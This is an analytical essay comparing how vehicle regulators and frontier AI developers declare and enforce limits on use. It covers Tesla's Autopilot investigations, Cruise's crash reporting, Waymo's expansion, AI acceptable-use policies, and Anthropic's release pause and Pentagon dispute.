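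Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a design limit that a carmaker proposes becomes a limit on lawful use once the transport secretary accepts it. The secretary authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances each feature may do so. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company answers for the vehicle after authorisation, and the secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

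California controls which automated vehicles can use its roads but, unlike European regulators, has no power to approve their design. Its motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. An applicant for deployment identifies the ODD and certifies that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. The applicant must also name common conditions, such as fog or wet roads, that the vehicle cannot handle reliably. The department can write the limits into the permit, as it did for Drive Pilot, and a maker that wants to operate on faster roads or in a larger area has to apply for an amendment. The state can also narrow the domain later, as it did for Waymo on freeways.

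Carmakers certify their vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of these standards tests whether an automated system can drive within a declared ODD. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate defects and order recalls. Its 2017 guidance encourages companies to document an ODD and publish a safety self-assessment, but both are voluntary.

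NHTSA has started to update this guidance, which will remain voluntary. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year, then combine draft chapters into a final document. The fifteen possible chapters include safety management, the safety case, roadworks and remote assistance. None has the ODD in its title, though several would be hard to write without discussing it.

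Global Technical Regulation 26 could eventually bring more binding duties. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process for bringing all or part of a regulation into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft conflicts with existing American standards. If the United States adopted the safety case under self-certification, a maker would presumably write one and certify it without needing an authority to accept it before sale. That would give NHTSA a useful document to examine after a crash, but not the power to refuse approval that makes the European review effective.

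The table sets the regimes side by side.

| Regime | Who sets the limits | Review before use | When the maker widens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157: Level 3 motorway features | Maker, under a legal ceiling | Authority assesses documents and tests the vehicle | Authority extends the approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426: driverless vehicles | Maker, within three uses | Authority makes spot checks and tests | Authority amends the approval, perhaps after more tests |
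| UN Regulation 185: Level 3 and above, not yet in force | Maker | Audit, safety case and confirmatory tests | Authority extends the approval |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Maker | Depends on how each country adopts it | Depends on national law |
| China, GB 44721-2026: from July 2027 | Follows the UN draft, with more detail | Government approval before sale | Ministry must approve software changes |
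| California | Maker, subject to permit conditions | State reviews the permit application | Maker applies for an amendment |
| Britain, 2024 Act: not fully in effect | Transport secretary specifies them in the authorisation | Secretary decides whether the vehicle is safe and lawful | Secretary varies the authorisation |
| US federal law | Maker, with no duty to declare an ODD | None | No approval needed |

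### Eriksson's objection

Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, doubts that approval before sale can do what people expect of it. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) identifies three ways the EU's 2022 regulation departs from ordinary vehicle approval. First, the ODD narrows what the authority has to consider. Second, scenario tests examine how the whole system behaves, whereas older rules examined particular components. Third, because of road testing and monitoring after sale, there is no longer a clear line between a vehicle under test and one in use.

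Eriksson builds on an account of why algorithms are hard to inspect and adds a reason specific to driving. Some behaviour emerges only when the vehicle meets other people on an open road, and no laboratory can reproduce all of those encounters. Eriksson argues that the regulation therefore never resolves the uncertainty during approval. Authorities and makers are left to keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on sale, which makes members of the public subjects in an experiment with no fixed end.

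Parts of the regulation support this reading. Once the authority is satisfied with the evidence, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for putting the vehicle into service, but the maker remains responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime. A maker that departs from the standard scenario parameters must also support its alternative assumptions with monitoring data.

A footnote in the regulation suggests that makers could aim for no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By a standard statistical rule, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to be 95% confident of having met that target. If it registered the full 1,500 vehicles allowed in a year and ran them day and night, this would take more than two years. So no company can show by driving alone, before approval, that its system meets the target. It has to argue from simulations, near misses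 and selected tests, and whether the argument was right becomes clear only later.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the UN rules as focused on outcomes, requiring a safety case where older rules would have prescribed tests. Regulators defend this approach on the grounds that a fixed list of tests would be easier to apply but would cover only a tiny share of the operational design domain, and makers could tune their systems to pass it. A safety case requires the maker to address the conditions that nobody tested, and the reporting duty gives authorities a way to find out if the maker's explanation was wrong. Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety".

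The defence is a convincing case against relying on fixed tests. It is a weaker answer to Eriksson's complaint about the public, since a better argument for an experiment gives pedestrians no more say in it. Regulators could reply that people already share the road with newly qualified drivers whom an examiner has tested for less than an hour. But a flaw in driving software can appear in every vehicle that runs it, whereas a new driver's mistakes are limited to that driver.

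Automated driving systems may also become more opaque. Japan has asked the UN group to consider systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such systems can depend less on detailed maps and may respond more flexibly, but their workings are hard to inspect, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. A maker of such a system could still declare a precise ODD and report how often the vehicle stayed within it, but would find it harder to explain, as a safety case is meant to, why the vehicle should behave safely in the untested parts of that ODD.

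If reports reveal a problem, a regulator can remove night driving or one type of road from the ODD without banning the whole system. People on the road stay at risk for longer if those reports arrive late or the regulator hesitates to narrow a domain it has already approved. The EU's cap on registrations limits how many people a mistaken approval can put at risk.

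## What carmakers' declarations have produced in practice

For most of the past decade, American investigators have examined what happens when drivers use Tesla's Autopilot on roads where the company says it should not be used. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver must supervise it constantly.

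### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran under a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them, found no sign that the driver had tried to brake or steer away. The car had not braked either, because Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing its path.

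Tesla's manual recommended Autosteer for limited-access roads, which vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps and where crossing traffic is rare. The highway at Williston, US-27A, has ordinary junctions, but the driver could still switch Autopilot on there because Tesla enforced some of its limits in software and only stated others in the manual.

| What the manual told drivers | What the car allowed |
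|---|---|
| Use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads | Autosteer wherever the car detected lane markings, once cruise control was on |
| Keep your hands on the wheel at all times | Above 45 mph, 1 to 5 minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning; at lower speeds, no warning except on some curves |
| Do not use cruise control on city streets, or in changing traffic among cyclists and pedestrians | Cruise control above 18 mph, limited to 45 mph if the car could not detect the speed limit |

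On the fatal trip the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

The manual was also loosely worded. One sentence allowed use on "highways and limited-access roads", and a driver could reasonably call US-27A a highway. On the next page, the manual specified highways with entry and exit ramps. The software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, apparently because the road has a central divider, and would have let the car travel at up to 90 mph there. ISO 34503 calls for a boundary objective enough to test, but Tesla's manual and software used three different boundaries between them.

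In 2017 the NTSB recommended that six makers of Level 2 systems, including Tesla, add safeguards restricting each system to the conditions they had designed it for. It also asked NHTSA, the federal regulator, to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so.

On 1 March 2019 a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, also in Florida. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway at about 11 mph. The car's driver had not braked, and died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also lists as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method.

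### Tesla's defence

Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain (ODD) limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NTSB (2021) objected in a letter to NHTSA that SAE International's J3016 standard treats a Level 2 ODD as limited. But the standard also leaves the driver to decide when to switch a feature on, and it does not specify whether the car should prevent the driver from using it in unsuitable conditions.

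Tesla also had grounds to say it had warned people. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions, and the car issued its own alerts. After the Williston crash, police cited the lorry driver for failing to yield. Tesla describes Autopilot as a more capable form of cruise control, and a driver who dozed off using ordinary cruise control would get little sympathy for blaming the carmaker.

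The regulator, NHTSA, held nearly the same view in June 2020. It told the NTSB that driver assistance inherently relies on an attentive driver to manage conditions such as weather, light and type of road, and that Level 2 technology is not meant to prevent drivers from breaking the law (NHTSA, 2020).

NHTSA also had practical reasons. Level 2 systems differ widely and change through software updates, but a federal standard has to be objective and practicable for all of them. Inspectors cannot easily try a system on a test track if it runs only on mapped roads. NHTSA saw no practical way to verify every system in every condition with a single method. It also said it had not found that Autopilot warranted a defect investigation.

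These are good reasons not to promise one test for everything, but weaker reasons to reject a rule about road type alone. The NTSB had pointed out that Level 2 cars could already identify the kind of road they were on, and Tesla's software was using that information to cap speeds. NHTSA could have started with road type and left fog and sun glare for later.

By early 2021 the NTSB had rated Tesla's response to its recommendation as unacceptable and the other five manufacturers' responses as acceptable. That October the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had not responded to the board's recommendations from four years earlier (Krisher, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, 2021).

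### The 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation, which covered 43,781 cars, after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB later complained that the agency had not thoroughly examined how drivers misused the system or what would happen if they kept using it outside its ODD.

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new investigation because of eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Fourteen months earlier, the agency had told the NTSB that it saw no need for a new investigation. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022, numbering it EA22-002.

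By then NHTSA had evidence that warnings were not enough. In footage from some of the crashes, the emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. In a group of eleven crashes, nine cars issued no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four of those issued none at all. The data indicated that the drivers' hands were on the wheel in all eleven, so a driver could satisfy the car's check while looking at something else. NHTSA rejected the idea that the driver alone was to blame in such cases.

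The investigators went on to review 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, sets aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
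- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance on wet roads.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it, and in 19 of those at least ten. Driver inattention was therefore a large part of the problem, as Tesla's defence implies. But NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) notes that drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for staying engaged.

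The agency sorted the crashes by what happened and not by type of road, so its totals do not measure how many drivers used Autopilot outside its declared domain. Some clearly did, including the driver of a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia. In July 2023, seven years after the crash at Williston, the car was travelling at highway speed when it hit a lorry turning across a rural highway with cross traffic. NHTSA also describes using Autopilot on low-grip roads as outside Tesla's recommendations.

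The totals also don't give a crash rate. Tesla generally receives crash data from its cars only when an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. Most other carmakers wait for customers to report a crash, so a comparison with them could overstate Tesla's relative number of crashes. NHTSA based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison of designs.

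Tesla was an outlier in that comparison. Its system was easy to switch on and worked in many places, but did little to check that the driver was paying attention. Autosteer switched off if the driver nudged the wheel, whereas other makers' systems paused and then resumed, making it easier for drivers to stay involved. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. It concluded that the mismatch between how freely the system could be used and how little it checked drivers' attention had led to foreseeable misuse, which apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

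The finding does not absolve the drivers. It says that Tesla could foresee what they would do, and so had to design for it. (In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury later divided the blame for another crash between the driver and the company.)

### A recall that left the roads open

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes basic Autosteer as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways". In the report, Tesla accepts that the system's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse, and repeats that the driver is the operator of the vehicle. Tesla also states that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

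The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks for drivers who use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. So Tesla still let people use the feature outside the domain it had declared in the same document. The NTSB had asked for a safeguard that would confine the system to its design conditions, but NHTSA closed its investigation without one.

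By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach that rate, but it measures installations, not changes in how people drive.

NHTSA doubted that the update was adequate and opened another inquiry on the day it closed EA22-002 (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already identified 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars with the update, and its preliminary tests had raised concerns. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. The inquiry covers use in "environments the system is not designed for", which the NTSB complained about in 2017.

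In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into whether Tesla's supervised self-driving software detects when visibility is too poor for it. This limit is harder to detect than the type of road, which NHTSA had looked at earlier. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine how well an updated version detects poor visibility, which cars can receive the update, how the cars warn the driver, and six recent incidents that may be related.

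The Autopilot case is mainly a failure of enforcement. Tesla declared a fairly sensible limit, though the manual worded it badly, and the car had much of the information needed to apply it. No American regulator had to approve the declaration or check that the software enforced it. NHTSA could act only by showing a defect, and by the time it did, two million cars needed updating.

### Why the level mattered in California

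California's motor vehicle department reviews the ODD of automated vehicles before it issues permits, but its permit rules apply only at Level 3 and above. In late 2020, when Tesla was trying out a feature for city streets with selected customers, it told the department that the feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 on general release. Tesla therefore needed no permit to release it to customers, and did not have to file the crash and disengagement reports that the state requires from companies testing automated vehicles.

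The classification was open to dispute. Under J3016, if a maker intends a prototype to drive itself eventually, the prototype is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Critics, including Philip Koopman, argued that Tesla's customers were in effect test drivers for such a system. The NTSB similarly complained in 2021 that Tesla was testing highly automated technology on public roads with limited oversight. Tesla answered that the version it meant to release would still need a driver.

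In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the features needed a permit, citing software updates, videos of dangerous driving and the federal investigations. Its formal case against the company, however, was about how Tesla marketed the features, not about permits.

Intent is a poor basis for deciding who needs a permit, because a company that wants to avoid one is also the authority on its own intent. The state could instead base the decision on what the system can do, such as whether it can turn left at a junction without the driver's input. That test would also cover many assistance features that drivers do supervise, and the department would have to decide whether those features are worth its time.

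Tesla cannot use the Level 2 argument for the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The company certified that the vehicle met federal standards and put a small number into service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to the vehicle. Even if the audit finds no problems, it would not show that Tesla had chosen a suitable ODD.

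### What Cruise told California

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, as it would normally do to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

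Cruise staff met officials from California's motor vehicle department the next day and played them a video, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection.

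The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also paid $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

Cruise's permits covered city streets at night, so a better-defined ODD would not have prevented the crash. The weakness was in the review that follows approval. The state could suspend a permit at once, but it left Cruise's cars on the road for three weeks, and for part of that time it did not know the most important fact about the crash. If the state's own account is right, it learned that fact only because a second agency had fuller information.

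The NTSB had seen a milder version of this problem in Las Vegas, where an automated shuttle had a minor crash on its first day of service. To import the shuttle, which lacked ordinary controls, the operator had assured NHTSA that trained attendants would be positioned where they could take over, but the NTSB found that the attendant on board could not easily reach the manual controller. NHTSA also invites companies to publish safety self-assessments but does not evaluate them, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that many contain no meaningful safety or technical information.

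NHTSA has a stronger tool in its 2021 standing order, which requires companies to report certain crashes, but it still depends on them to comply. In October 2025 the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) as part of an audit of whether the company had met the order's requirements. The request concerned numerous reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes.

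### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

In Europe, Tesla needed an authority's approval before it could sell FSD Supervised, its more capable driver assistance system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted a provisional approval. Under EU law, other countries can recognise such an approval on their own roads while the EU decides whether to extend it to the whole bloc.

In September, the Czech Republic became the seventh European country to recognise Tesla's FSD system (Vimal, *Czech Republic grants provisional approval to Tesla's FSD system*, 2026). Finland followed in November, before an EU-wide decision. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Tesla made several changes to win regulators' acceptance, most notably removing references to autonomous driving.

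Removing those references addresses one of NHTSA's criticisms of Autopilot, that the name encouraged drivers to trust it too much. NHTSA raised this more than eight years after Tesla began selling the feature, and Tesla kept the name through the recall. The European authorities could insist on the wording because Tesla needed their approval. But the American record gives little reason to expect that better wording alone will keep drivers' eyes on the road.

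In June, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's self-driving software unless the company removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). The driver at Williston had set Autopilot to 74 mph on a road with a limit of 65, and NHTSA held in 2020 that a Level 2 system need not prevent this. A supporter of Tesla could argue the same today, on the grounds that the driver chooses the speed and pays the fine.

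I think the disagreement that review before sale produces is useful, because someone has to decide openly which limits are the driver's responsibility and which are the software's.

Until the EU decides, each country's recognition of an approval applies only within that country, so a Tesla driver can lose permission to use the software by crossing a border, even though the road and the car haven't changed.

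### Waymo's widening domain

Waymo started with a small domain and added to it. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix suburbs. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, and the following year the state allowed it to expand into Los Angeles. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after carrying its own employees on freeways for nearly two years.

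The company can enforce its boundary more easily than Tesla can. It owns the cars, chooses their routes and can call them back, and no customer can switch the system on somewhere else. When freeway roadworks proved too difficult in 2026, the company could take its cars off the freeways and keep running them on city streets.

The safety figures for city streets are good. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the company had counted 127 million driverless miles, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

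Waymo's own staff made these comparisons, which have other limits too. People leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own, so the researchers had to estimate how many crashes human drivers hadn't reported. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

Deaths are still too rare to support firm conclusions. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would produce only one or two deaths over 127 million miles. The 2025 paper also covers city streets but not freeways, and its results don't show how safe Waymo's cars are on roads the company added later.

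A good average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to correct its cars' behavior around school buses. According to CBT News, NHTSA was investigating a year later whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles, and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update. School buses are an ordinary part of the streets that Waymo declares it can handle, so the cars were inside their declared domain when they broke the rules.

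## What frontier AI developers declare about use

AI developers once described the limits of their models in terms close to an operational design domain (ODD). In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a short document naming its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. This model card would also give separate test results for conditions that might affect performance, including the people in the data, the camera or other instrument, and surroundings such as lighting.

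"Model Cards for Model Reporting", a 2019 paper, includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out using the program to infer emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs recorded whether a face appeared to smile, not how the person felt. OpenAI's card for GPT-2, also from 2019, advised against any use that needed the generated text to be true, because the model did not distinguish fact from fiction.

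Lists like these get harder to write as models become more capable, and developers came to rely on rules about customers' conduct. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions in such rules from 30 developers. It found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. Some restrictions protect the developer's business from competitors. Anthropic, for example, still bars customers from using Claude's outputs to train other AI models without permission, which ConductAtlas notes directly affects developers who want to fine-tune a model on them.

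Anthropic has changed its rules for high-stakes uses since Klyman's survey. In June 2024 it already had extra requirements for high-risk uses, separate from the standards for everyone. A later update applied those requirements only to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The November 2026 policy has no such restriction, so a bank that uses Claude to set someone's credit limit must now have a qualified person review the recommendation, even if the borrower never sees Claude's output.

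Google has changed its use policy less. In December 2024, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced simpler wording, with no new rules and no change in enforcement.

### Banned uses and conditional uses

Developers ban some uses for everyone. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits, among other things, content that relates to child sexual abuse, facilitates violent extremism or helps people harm themselves. The company uses both automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, according to the help page Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic's longer list of banned uses includes designing weapons, faking statements by election candidates, and making or suggesting decisions about whom to arrest.

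Many of the bans depend on facts that the model cannot observe. Anthropic lets a customer search for weaknesses in a computer system only with the owner's permission, though the code that Claude reads may be identical either way. A bank may screen an account for fraud with the account holder's consent, but nobody may track a person's online activity without consent. Like the car with no smoke detector, Claude has a clear limit but must rely on what the customer says to know whether it applies.

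Other uses are allowed with safeguards. Anthropic lists eleven areas in which a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation, including law, medicine, personal finance, insurance, housing and public benefits. This requirement covers advice to an individual but not general information. A housing charity's chatbot may explain how eviction works without review, but a qualified person must check its advice to a tenant about her own eviction notice before she receives it.

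The policy deliberately lets an insurer pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law allows, but requires human review before the insurer refuses the claim or pays only part of it. Reviewers can then spend their time on decisions where a mistake would hurt the claimant, although an insurer also loses money when it pays a claim wrongly.

Anthropic's rules for machinery are the closest to those for an automated vehicle. They require operating limits that work independently of Claude and a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, which is much like the minimal risk condition of a driverless car. Household devices are exempt if they operate within the manufacturer's built-in limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort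 or inconvenience.

Google, like OpenAI, requires human supervision of some automated decisions. Its policy bars unsupervised decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and housing.

xAI's policy of January 2025 is far shorter and more general. People may use the service as they see fit, as long as they obey the law, harm nobody and respect the company's guardrails.

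DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. It dropped its detailed limits on their use. Its licence for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, banned military use and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. A month later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use. DeepSeek's chat service still has rules, but they don't bind someone who runs the model on their own computers.

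### Who may use a model

AI developers often set limits by customer, whereas a driving feature's ODD doesn't normally depend on who owns the car. Anthropic restricts access to supported regions and has additional rules for products that serve children. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. The few companies that large are mostly Meta's competitors.

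Vetting lets a developer relax a safeguard for some people only. Anthropic blocks or limits some outputs in real time, including in cybersecurity, where a request from a defender can look just like one from an attacker. Customers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. Those Anthropic accepts get the same model with adjusted safeguards, so it will do more for them than for the public.

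Developers can also restrict access to a whole model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

The last kind of limit is one that a developer negotiates with a single customer. Anthropic negotiates such limits with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the potential harms. Meta made a broader exception in November 2024, when it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama despite its policy's ban on military use.

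### What the declarations leave out

The table compares four developers' terms with the elements of a driving declaration. For Meta it uses the documents published with Llama 4.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Bans; eleven areas that need review | Bans; limits on licensed advice | Bans | Bans; commercial and research use intended |
| User | Supported regions; vetting for some cyber and biology work | Exceptions for approved partners | Age and region limits in separate terms | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
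| Environment | None for text; customer chooses limits for machinery | None | None | Twelve supported languages |
| Degree of autonomy | Human review; someone able to stop machinery | Human review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Human supervision of some harmful decisions | No general rule |
| Tests behind the limits | None in the policy | None in the policy | None in the policy | Image understanding tested with up to five images |

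Developers say the most about tasks and the least about environment. A language model has something like an environment, which includes the language of the conversation, the length of the documents and the other software it is connected to. Meta comes closest to declaring one. Anyone can tell that someone who gives Llama 4 six images, or writes to it in Polish, has gone beyond what Meta tested or supports.

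Developers publish test results separately, in system cards, the long reports that accompany major models. They organise these results mainly by ability and hazard, such as skill at coding or willingness to help with biological weapons. An employer could read a whole system card and still not know how often the model would rank a good candidate too low. The policy would permit the employer to use the model for hiring, with a reviewer, without any evidence that the model does this well.

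Some laws now require developers to publish intended uses, but a tester can check very little against a statement such as "intended for commercial and research use".

### Anthropic's release pause

A developer can also find that its limits are adequate but that it cannot enforce them well enough. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These programs screen users' requests and the model's output for signs of a banned use. Anthropic had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

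The six weeks in that headline refer to a training delay, not to the release pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The release pause applies to models that already exist, and it depends on the classifiers improving, not on a date. Anthropic also delayed the full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

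In driving terms, Anthropic has kept a car off the market because the software that detects the edge of its domain isn't good enough for that car. Such software can become inadequate even if the rules stay the same. A classifier that misses one request in a thousand may be tolerable when the model can give an attacker little help, but not when the next model can give a great deal. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

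Tesla, by comparison, went on selling Autopilot for years after investigators told it that drivers were using the feature outside its declared domain. But Anthropic set the standard that its classifiers failed, and it will decide when they pass. Under the EU's vehicle rules, by contrast, the approval authority chooses tests at the boundary of the declared domain and can refuse to approve the vehicle. Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and given them what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. They may notice if Anthropic resumes releases too early, but the decision is still Anthropic's. Amodei wants legislation that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators at other companies too.

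### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US military demanded that Anthropic remove limits it had negotiated for national security work. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

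Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's later opinion, describes what happened next. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. In its brief to the court, Anthropic (2026) called the department's change of position an "about-face".

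On 27 February Hegseth publicly instructed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also cancelled its contracts with the company and stopped other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

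Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had acted under two separate laws. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

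Anthropic lost its challenge in Washington to the designation under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

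The label therefore still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

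### Who should set the limit

The government's practical argument is that a military cannot depend on a tool if the supplier may stop it from working. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the court's opinion, restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. A commander would reasonably want to settle such questions beforehand.

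The government also argues that nobody else should add to the limits that Congress and the courts impose, which still apply under "any lawful use". The majority agreed that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the technology's risks.

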